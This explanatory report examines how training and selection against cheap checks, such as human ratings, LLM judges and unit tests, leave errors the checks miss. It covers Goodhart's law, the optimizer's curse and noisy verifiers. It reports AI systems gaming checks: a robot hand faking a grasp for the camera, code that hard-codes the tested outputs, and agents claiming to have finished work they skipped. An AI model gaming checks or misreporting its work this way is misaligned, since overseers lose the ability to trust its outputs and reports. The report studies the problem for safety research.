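# Errors that pass cheap checks because outputs are optimized to look plausible

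## What a check sees and what it misses

Some mistakes in an AI system's work remain after a person or a program has checked and accepted it. The problem is most familiar from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and users can rarely verify every piece of text or code these models write, so they rely on quicker tests. Developers also train the models by rewarding outputs that pass quick tests, so the models tend to lose the faults those tests detect and keep the rest. AI safety researchers study the problem because people are giving AI systems more and more work that is slow to check.

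### Property, appearance and check

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software on tasks for which nobody had written a formula for success. They had people compare short clips of the system's behaviour and pick the better one, and they trained the system on those choices. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging saw the scene from a single camera, and the system learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, where the hand only seemed to be holding it (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*).

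The team wanted a hand to hold an object, and the check was a person looking at a picture from one camera angle. In the picture, a hand hovering in the right spot overlaps the object just as a hand holding it does, so the judges could not tell the two apart. The team improved the check by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

The same distinction applies to ordinary office work. A reference should point to a source that exists and supports the claim beside it, but the usual check is a glance to see whether the author, title, journal and year look plausible and are in the right format. A program should do the right thing on every input it is meant to handle, but the check may be a handful of unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A summary should be faithful to the original, but the person rating it often hasn't read the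 original and so rates how clear and complete the summary seems.

How plausible an output looks depends on the check. For a person reading code, appearance includes sensible names and helpful comments. A test suite checks only the values the program returns on the tested inputs, so an ugly program and an elegant one look identical if they return the same values. A wrong output need not look sloppy, either. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of mathematics done with an AI system, describes reductions (steps that turn one problem into another) that were subtly mistaken but read no differently from sound ones. It also describes a case where a solver returned no solution and the user could not tell whether none existed or the program had a rounding error.

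### Cheap checks, deep checks and two kinds of mistake

A cheap check tests an output for something other than correctness, and takes much less effort than establishing whether the output is correct. A deep check takes more time and effort, such as finding the cited article and reading it. People who evaluate a cheap check treat the deep check's result as the truth. This is a convention, since experts and long test suites also make mistakes, and some work has no adequate deep check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. It argues that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks. On those tasks, even a panel of careful reviewers may be a poor substitute for the truth.

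A verifier is anything that carries out a check, such as a person, a program, a test suite, a proof checker or another language model.

People have understandable reasons to settle for quick checks. A large change to a program with few tests can take far more effort to verify than to accept, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a cost-benefit model that predicts reviewers will engage shallowly in that situation. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) adds that double-checking can use up the hours an AI tool saved.

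A verifier can pass a wrong output (a false accept) or fail a right one (a false reject). Suppose an editor gets 100 references from a chatbot, passes the ones that look complete, and then looks up all 100 in a library. The counts below are invented.

| | Library search: right | Library search: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Glance: pass** | 76 | 5 (false accepts) |
| **Glance: fail** | 4 (false rejects) | 15 |

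The glance is useful here because it catches 15 of the 20 bad references, but it also rejects four good ones, perhaps because the chatbot left out their page numbers. If the editor stops there, 81 references remain, five of them bad. A second glance at those 81 will probably not help much, because they all look complete.

Mistakes like those five are surviving errors, meaning errors that remain in an output after it has passed the check used to select it. The term "false accept" describes a verdict on a whole output, so an accepted summary with several surviving errors counts as one false accept.

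Many papers use "false positive" and "false negative" for the two mistakes a check can make, but not consistently. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, a false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using language models for economic theory, a false negative is a real flaw that the verifier misses. Both terms describe a wrong output getting through, but the survey treats a pass as the positive result, whereas the economics paper treats finding a flaw as the positive result. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid the confusion.

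### How outputs come to fit the check

Optimization pressure is the extent to which people have trained models, or filtered or chosen outputs, to pass a given check. It can affect AI work in several ways, and more than one applies to most answers from a commercial chatbot.

Language models learn first by imitation, as developers train them on a very large body of text, much of it by people, until they predict it well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) divides the plausible strings a model could produce into valid ones and errors, and shows that a well-trained model should be expected to produce some errors even if its training text contained none. The difficulty lies with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, because a model can learn what a statement about a birthday looks like without being able to work out the date. When the researchers asked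 three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles, which were all believable for a computer scientist but wrong.

Imitation directly produces text that resembles what competent people write, and a reader's glance is largely a test for that resemblance. Imitation therefore belongs on the list, though it is a slight stretch to call it optimization for passing a check, since nobody checks outputs at this stage. Among people, the resemblance carries some information. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* observes that someone who gets calculus wrong is also likely to answer calculus questions with "I don't know". Readers who have learned to expect such signals may not get them from a language model. Kalai and colleagues argue that later grading makes this worse, because most standard tests of language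 models give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only help.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains a model to produce answers people approve of. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Then they train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

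This procedure uses the rating in place of the answer's quality, and the reward model's score in place of the rating. Lambert describes the score as at best a proxy, and warns that with enough training it keeps rising while the answers get worse. One symptom is long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval should concentrate a model's remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their inference from how the training works is plausible, but they do not measure the effect.

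Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. This is a large language model instructed to evaluate another model's output. Its checks are quick but can be very easy to pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which LLM judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

For mathematics and code, developers can replace opinions with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores each output with a programmatic check such as an answer key or unit tests. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the *n*th Fibonacci number. The model receives a reward of 1 if the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A correct function would pass, but so would one that stored those three results and returned nonsense for every other input, because the tests don't check those inputs.

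Programmatic checks can also reject correct answers. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", even though the two are equal. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimization in domains with programmatic checks, which is one reason most developers see no need for a reward model there. The survey by Gupta and Joshi gives reason to doubt that robustness, since it includes cases in which models learned to satisfy a programmatic check without doing the task.

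Selection can also happen after training, without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several candidate answers and submits the one that a verifier rates highest. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, points out that this succeeds only if one of the candidates is right and the verifier picks it. Generating more candidates makes a right answer more likely to appear, but doesn't guarantee that the verifier will pick it, because a wrong but convincing answer also becomes more likely to appear. Using several judges is only a partial remedy, as Iyengar finds that they all tend to accept the same plausible wrong answer.

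Users make the last selection, keeping what looks good and discarding or redoing the rest. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of them, Claude produced an output such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in those conversations gave more careful instructions than users in the others, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. Yet they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. The polished output may have made them less cautious. Anthropic also mentions other explanations, for instance that people tested the app or showed the draft to a colleague outside the conversation, where the study could not observe them. The differences are small, and the study cannot establish what caused them.

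There is firmer evidence that such errors get past people who had good reason to check for them. Axios reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a published book about how AI reshapes reality.

### Which errors belong to the subject

The subject is narrower than surviving errors in general. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The output is wrong, meaning that it lacks the property wanted.
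2. It passes the check in use.
3. It passes at least partly because somebody trained or selected outputs on that check or on one like it.

The third condition matters most and is the hardest to establish. Outsiders seldom know exactly how a company trained its model, and even with full records it may be unclear whether a particular mistake got through because of the training or by luck. The best evidence comes from comparisons, for example between the same model before and after training on a check. An error can qualify whether or not the model has anything like an intent to mislead, because none of the conditions requires one.

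A typo that an editor misses in a chatbot's summary falls outside the subject of this report. The text is wrong and it passed the check, but the typo did not help it pass, and training did not favour the typo. If anything, training discourages typos, and Kalai and colleagues list spelling mistakes among the errors that language models avoid.

An invented reference in perfect format passes a quick check because it has the features a reader sees at a glance, even though the source does not exist. The model learned those features by imitation, and later training on human ratings may well have reinforced them, since few raters would have looked up the source.

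A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is harder to classify, because whether it counts as an error depends on what the user needs. There is no error if the user needs only the number, but if the user needs a valid derivation, the output is wrong and a check of the final number wrongly accepts it. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about training, where what the reward should reflect is itself a choice.

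*RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, shows why it matters whether a check covers only the verdict or also the explanation. A reviewer that calls a faulty design "buggy" gets credit even if the fault it describes does not exist, so a reviewer that rejects nearly everything will get a lot of credit this way. The paper therefore includes an audit of the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections. Across all the models, 94% named the real defect, but one weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, correctly explained only 41% of the buggy designs. An engineer deciding whether to send a design back may need only the verdict, but an engineer who has to repair it needs the explanation, and a check of the verdict alone would miss an imaginary defect.

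Most of the evidence on such errors comes from citations, code, summaries, and models' reports on their own work. Invented references to articles and books were already notorious by 2023, when Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* singled them out as a particularly troublesome kind of falsehood. Code can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail on an input that none of the tests covers. Summaries can add or omit things, and *One note in three* (2026) looks for both faults in the notes of AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's consultation for readers who mostly weren't in the room. Agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also report on their own work, and Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that said they had finished after skipping the harder parts.

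## Why passing a check leaves the errors it cannot see

The expectation that errors will collect wherever a check fails to detect them rests on four premises:

1. The check tests something other than the property people want.
2. People keep outputs, or train models to produce outputs, because they pass the check.
3. Some wrong outputs pass, and the model can produce them.
4. People then use the same check, or one that misses the same errors, to assure themselves that the work is right.

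If all four conditions hold, most errors in accepted work will be of kinds that the check misses, and running the check again will not reveal them. This does not imply that many errors remain, since a good check may leave very few.

### Objections to the premises

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as oracles, meaning verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. But Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, and somebody has to translate the original question into that statement. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, including statements so empty that proving them meant nothing. They also cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before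 proving them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 in every 100 answers it certified were wrong. This section's argument does not apply when a mathematician has written the statement carefully and wants exactly that theorem, but few other kinds of work have a check this good.

People may also select less strictly than the argument suggests. Many users take a chatbot's first answer, and a check that nobody acts on has no effect on which errors they receive. Still, developers have already trained the model on ratings or tests. Light selection also works in the same direction as heavy selection. An editor who rejects only the references with no year removes some visible errors but no invisible ones. A more serious objection is that training on a check can teach a model to do the task properly, which reduces errors of every kind. This does happen, and it is why developers train models this way,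 but the total number of errors can fall while the check becomes less and less able to find those that remain.

Some wrong outputs pass, but it matters whether the same ones pass every time. If a verifier's mistakes were random, a second check would catch many of them. *UniScale* (2026), a paper on choosing between models and repeated attempts, examined a verifier's scores on 105,840 answers to 210 questions. It concluded that wrong answers got high scores because the verifier was uncertain, not because it systematically overrated them. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 81% of the time.

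But *UniScale* bases its conclusion on how widely scores vary across different wrong answers, which doesn't show that the same wrong answer would get a different score next time. Iyengar measured agreement on individual answers by giving eight LLM judges 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. A third of the answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Verifiers probably differ in how repeatable their mistakes are, so it seems unsafe to assume the mistakes are random without measuring.

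The premise about assurance is in principle the easiest to escape, because a company could train a model on one check and audit it with another. Two checks that miss different errors are much better than one, but in practice the second check often resembles the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading LLM judges are worth about two independent votes. Bowkis and colleagues expect similar overlap among AI agents that share training data and among human reviewers, who have biases in common. In their hypothetical example, ten research papers each give evidence that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they provide far less evidence than ten independent papers would.

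### What a pass is worth

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong follows from Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the share of all outputs that are right, *t* the probability that a right output passes, and *f* the probability that a wrong output passes. Right outputs that pass make up *tp* of the total, and wrong outputs that pass make up *f*(1 − *p*). So

P(wrong | pass) = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

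This example uses two invented tasks and a check that passes every right output, so *t* = 1. A wrong output is "visibly wrong" if it fails the check and "invisibly wrong" if it passes.

| | Right | Visibly wrong | Invisibly wrong | Pass the check | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy task** | 60% | 35% | 5% | 65% | 5/65 = 7.7% |
| **Hard task** | 5% | 75% | 20% | 25% | 20/25 = 80% |

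Filtering cuts the error rate from 40% to 7.7% on the easy task and from 95% to 80% on the hard one, but it also hides the errors that remain. Before filtering, someone who ran the check on the hard task would see 75 of every 100 outputs fail and conclude that the task was too hard for the model. After filtering, every output passes, even though four in five are wrong. Rerunning the check finds none of these errors because the remaining outputs have already passed it.

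Most of the difference between the two tasks comes from their difficulty. The check passes 12.5% of the wrong outputs on the easy task (5 out of 40) and 21% on the hard task (20 out of 95). But even if it passed only 12.5% on the hard task, 70% of the accepted outputs would still be wrong, because there are so few right ones to accept. People who have learned to trust a pass on easy tasks may therefore be badly misled on hard ones, even if the check catches the same share of wrong outputs on both.

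Adding a different check can catch errors that repeating the first check would miss. Suppose the second check also passes every right output but fails nine in ten of the wrong outputs that passed the first. On the hard task, 5 right outputs and 2 wrong ones would then remain out of every 100, and the share of wrong outputs among those that pass would fall from 80% to 29%.

### Trying again until something passes

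When an output fails a check, the obvious response is to generate another. Suppose a system makes *N* attempts at a task and submits one of those that pass, or nothing if none do. Let *a* be the probability that a single attempt is right and passes, and *s* the probability that it passes at all. Iyengar shows that the probability of submitting a right answer is

(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*]

The part in square brackets is the probability that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the probability that a passing answer is right, and it does not depend on the number of attempts. On the hard task, *a* is 5% and *s* is 25%, which gives the following results.

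| Attempts | Nothing passes | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Wrong among answers submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 31.6% | 13.7% | 54.7% | 80% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 18.9% | 75.5% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 19.9% | 79.7% | 80% |

More attempts produce more right answers, and four times as many wrong ones that pass the check. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 64%, but the system submits a right answer only 20% of the time because the check cannot distinguish right answers from the wrong ones that pass.

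Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on computer programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with limited tests for each exercise, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests. They used the original tests as the cheap check and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended tests. They collected at least 200 attempts per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

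Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, some of those models could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study. More attempts at a given exercise cannot raise the share of a weaker model's passing programs that are right, so it cannot match the stronger model when that share is below the stronger model's accuracy on one attempt. The effect came largely from exercises with poor tests. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded the numbers down to integers passed because the original tests contained only integers.

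The team then gave 1 point for a right program, a penalty of between 0 and 8 points for a wrong program that passed the tests, and 0 points for submitting nothing. Computing time did not affect the score. With a penalty of 4 points, the best policy for all four models was to give up after five attempts or fewer. If the penalty was high enough, the best policy was not to try at all.

Extra attempts can do harm even when the share of wrong answers on each task stays constant, because tasks differ in difficulty and easy ones tend to pass early. In an even mix of the easy and hard tasks from the first table, 28% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are wrong. The tasks that reach a second attempt are more often hard ones, and 40% of the answers that pass there are wrong. By the fifth attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and 72% of the answers that pass are wrong. Stroebl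 and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, although for some models the rise was gradual and many more attempts were worthwhile. They could not explain the difference between models.

Their experiments covered only short coding exercises with tests written by people, and the models are now old. The formula does not depend on the tasks or the models, but the size of the effect does. Iyengar later tested the same idea on mathematics, science questions and software engineering as well as code. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, produced at least one right answer to 98% of the problems when given enough attempts. The most common answer, which is often used in place of a check, was right on only about 43%.

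Iyengar also measured how often a wrong program passes HumanEval's original tests. Across 17 models, the rate rose with ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that the weaker models were less reliable, because they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. A stronger model's wrong programs can pass more often and still make up a smaller share of its passing programs, because it writes fewer wrong ones. If Vicuna were right on 10% of its attempts and GPT-4o on 90% (both figures are invented), 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

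Asking LLM judges the same question repeatedly gives mixed results. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls. On MATH-500, voting raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the system's accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter, and accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points when the system had 64 candidates to choose from. Voting amplifies the majority verdict on each answer, so it helps only where most judges reject most wrong answers.

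The limit on what resampling can achieve depends on the check, so improving the check can raise it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a language model gets better at choosing among agents' attempts when it scores them on a finer scale, evaluates each one several times and assesses separate criteria. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that how far resampling falls short also depends on how well the model's own attempts cover the good answers. These findings are reasons to measure the limit for each combination of model and check, but a limit remains as long as some wrong answers pass.

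### Choosing the highest score

Many checks return a score instead of a pass or a fail, and the system submits the output with the highest score. Even if each output's score is correct on average, the selected output's score will tend to be too high, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. The selected output scores at least as high as the output that is truly best. The best output's score equals its value on average, and no other output has a higher value. So the selected output's average score is at least as high as its average value, and it is higher whenever noise sometimes changes which output is selected.

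Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for a choice among three options. The noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. If all three options are worth exactly zero, the highest score averages 0.85. If their true values are one unit apart, the highest score is too high by 0.54 on average (the original paper had put this at 0.22), and the best option gets that score 73% of the time. At three units apart, the average overestimate shrinks to 0.07 and the best option scores highest 98% of the time. Choosing the option with the highest score is sensible in all these cases, but that score is too high on average, especially when the options are hard to tell apart.

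When people accept something because its estimated value clears a threshold, its actual value will, on average, be lower than the estimate. Marks (2013) calls this the satisficer's curse. The same thing happens when people pick the option with the highest estimate.

The optimizer's curse is close to one form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, the score equals quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that happens to raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the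 best player.

The extremal form occurs when selection reaches unusual cases in which the score no longer tracks quality. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that give false readings above the wind speeds they were designed for. A reward model has a similar problem with answers unlike any its human raters saw.

In the causal form, somebody changes the score without changing the quality behind it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial form, another party influences the measure to serve its own goals.

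These categories overlap, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one hardly seems to be what Goodhart had in mind. The categories are still worth separating because their remedies differ. Someone who knows how noisy a score is can correct for regressional error by marking down high scores, as *Embedded Agency* suggests, but this does not help much if the outputs are full of padding.

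In the regressional case, harder selection usually improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can also bring no improvement. They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is true quality and *X* is error, and study how the average quality of accepted outputs changes as the acceptance threshold rises. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. If *X* is independent of *V* and its tail is light enough, average quality rises without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. If *X* is heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare, and *V* has a much lighter tail, average quality falls back towards that of the unselected outputs.

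Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an output's score equals its quality, except that one output in a thousand has an unrelated feature that adds 10 points. About 96% of the outputs scoring above 2 do so on quality alone. If the threshold rises to 5, fewer than one output in three million is good enough to pass on quality alone, while almost every output with the unrelated feature still passes, so nearly everything accepted is of ordinary quality. In this example, quality would start to matter again above a threshold of 10. If the error were heavy-tailed, quality would never start to matter again, because at any threshold a larger error would remain a likelier way to pass than higher quality.

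Developers who use RLHF usually penalize a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, partly to avoid such outcomes. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the error in the score is heavy-tailed. The model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score while barely changing its behaviour and without becoming more useful.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that catastrophic failure of this kind was not common among such models. But light tails are not enough for safety, because the reassuring result also requires the error to be independent of quality. They give a counterexample in which a check scores very good and very bad outputs exactly but adds a lot of noise to the scores of mediocre ones. As the threshold rises, almost all the outputs that pass are mediocre ones with lucky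 scores. They think independence fails in practice, and suggest that this could explain why quality has declined in experiments with overoptimized reward models.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion about tails in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They prove that the tail of the error determines whether further optimization is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where error and quality are not independent. These results apply most naturally to reward models and other open-ended scores. The Bayes calculation better describes a test suite that returns only pass or fail, because such a suite cannot produce extreme scores.

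### What training adds to filtering

Unlike a filter, which only discards failed outputs, training changes what the model produces. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning that Kwa and colleagues use in one of their proofs, training multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If every pass earns the same reward, correct outputs and outputs whose errors the check misses get the same factor, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed.

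On the hard task, the model starts with 5% right, 20% invisibly wrong and 75% visibly wrong outputs. If training makes each passing output ten times as likely relative to each failing one, the shares become 15%, 62% and 23%. With more training they approach 20%, 80% and 0%, the same shares that unlimited resampling would produce. Accuracy has then quadrupled, but the pass rate has risen from 25% to nearly 100%, so anyone who judged the model by its pass rate would believe that the task was solved. Training has also removed nearly all the visible failures from the model's raw output, where they might have warned a suspicious user.

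This idealization treats each task separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns on one task affects the others. A method learned on easy tasks may carry over to hard ones and raise the share of right answers there. But a trick that gets past the check on every task can also carry over, and training rewards it on all of them, while it rewards most skills only on the tasks they suit.

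A rough calculation shows how much faster a trick that always passes the check could spread than a useful habit. Suppose developers repeatedly sample outputs from an even mix of the easy and hard tasks, keep the ones that pass, and train the model to reproduce them in the same proportions. Ordinary attempts pass 45% of the time, and assume this rate improves only slowly. The trick then becomes about 2.2 times as common, relative to ordinary attempts, in each round. If it starts in one output in a thousand, it will appear in about 5% of outputs after five rounds and 75% after ten. A useful habit that guarantees a right answer on one task in twenty, and makes no difference on the rest, gains only about 6% per round. Starting from the same share, it would still appear in fewer than two outputs in a thousand after ten rounds.

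The comparison somewhat understates how fast skill can spread, since a model can learn to use a habit only where it helps, and the habit would then spread much faster on those tasks. The trick's advantage also shrinks as ordinary attempts get better, and disappears if they always pass. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the model picks up the skill or the trick first. A model cannot be rewarded for a trick it never tries, and Gupta and Joshi cite controlled training experiments in which the damage depended on the product of how often the model used the trick at the start and how much more reward the trick earned than other outputs.

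## What happens when a model trains against a faulty checker

In theory, a trick that always fools a verifier can spread quickly during training. Experiments can show whether real models find such tricks and keep using them. Some studies surveyed by Gupta and Joshi conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough for training, while others conclude that wrong rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi argue that most of this conflict comes from mixing different kinds of verifier mistakes, and that the kind of mistake matters more than the error rate.

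*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones. Errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, as when a program reverses one verdict in ten at random. They are systematic if their probability depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as its format. A systematic false accept is exploitable if the model can produce the feature that causes it often enough for training to reinforce that feature.

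A model cannot learn to trigger a checker's random mistakes, because no feature of a wrong answer changes its chance of passing. Some systematic mistakes are not exploitable either. If an answer key has a wrong entry, a model may learn that wrong answer, but doing so doesn't help it on other questions.

### Why random mistakes mostly slow learning

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO compares the scores of several answers to the same question, then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

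With *t*, *f* and *p* as before (the pass rates of right and wrong answers, and the share of answers that are right), the average reward is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). Compared with that average, a right answer can expect

*t* − [*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)] = (*t* − *f*)(1 − *p*)

and a wrong answer can expect

*f* − [*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)] = −(*t* − *f*)*p*

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − *p* and −*p*. Random mistakes multiply both by the same factor:

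*J* = *t* − *f* = 1 − (false-accept rate) − (false-reject rate)

Statisticians call *J* Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that passes wrong answers more often than right ones. A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a *J* of 0.7, so it still pushes the model in the right direction on average, but less strongly than a perfect one would.

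Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this factor to predict how accuracy changes during training. In their simplest model,

rate of change of *p* = *η* (*J*/*σ*) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since everything else on the right is positive, the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%, however slowly, provided the model sometimes gets the answer right to begin with. They calculate that a verifier with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

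They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs and randomly reversing some of the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| *J* | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
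| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed near *J* = 0, as predicted. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they do not establish whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. The simple equation also leaves out the common penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, training settles at an accuracy that depends on *J*, and longer training does not make up for the checker's mistakes.

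At a *J* of 0.3, false accepts did somewhat more harm than false rejects. The standard deviation may explain this. When 13% of answers are right, *σ* is 0.44 for a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers and 0.19 for one that rejects 70% of right answers. The equation therefore predicts that learning starts more than twice as fast with false rejects.

All this assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. The hard task from the previous section breaks that assumption. Before training, its *J* is 0.79 and the equation predicts near-perfect accuracy, but accuracy could not rise above 20%. As training removes the visible errors, the false-accept rate among the remaining wrong outputs climbs from 21% towards 100% and *J* falls towards 0, which cannot be detected by measuring *J* only before training.

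### Experiments with reversed rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of random noise in rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that wrong answers to those problems earned 1 and right answers earned 0. When they reversed 40%, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when they reversed none. Training failed when they reversed 50%.

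Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give a short derivation that explains this tolerance. Reversing all the rewards in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is

(1 − *q*)*A* − *qA* = (1 − 2*q*)*A*

At 40% this leaves a fifth of the original signal, still pointing the right way, and at 50% it leaves nothing.

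But the result reflects the model as much as the noise. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases from a list of 40, such as "we know that". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model went back over its reasoning until it ran out of space. They conclude that training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. If so, MATH-500 is an easy test for a faulty verifier, because almost any reward can draw out those abilities.

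The related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also have seen the test questions before. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. They also report that random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points and correct rewards by 29.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy or random rewards on Qwen2.5 models did not carry over to the Llama and OLMo families. When Lv and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of questions reversed, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although the theory predicted only slower learning because *J* was 0.4.

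The effect of noise also depends on whether it reverses whole groups or single answers. Lv and colleagues expected reversals of single answers to have little effect on final performance, but Plesner and colleagues found that they did more harm than reversals of whole groups. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, and its best score without noise was 0.900. Reversing 10% of whole groups gave 0.891, and reversing 10% of single answers gave 0.864, although they ran the single-answer version only twice.

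One likely reason is that training compares answers within a group. If all eight answers in a group are right, the model should learn nothing from the comparison, even if all eight rewards are reversed, because they are still equal. But if the verifier wrongly rejects just one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, which pushes the model strongly away from a right answer. If each reward had a 10% chance of being reversed independently, 57% of such groups would contain at least one reversal.

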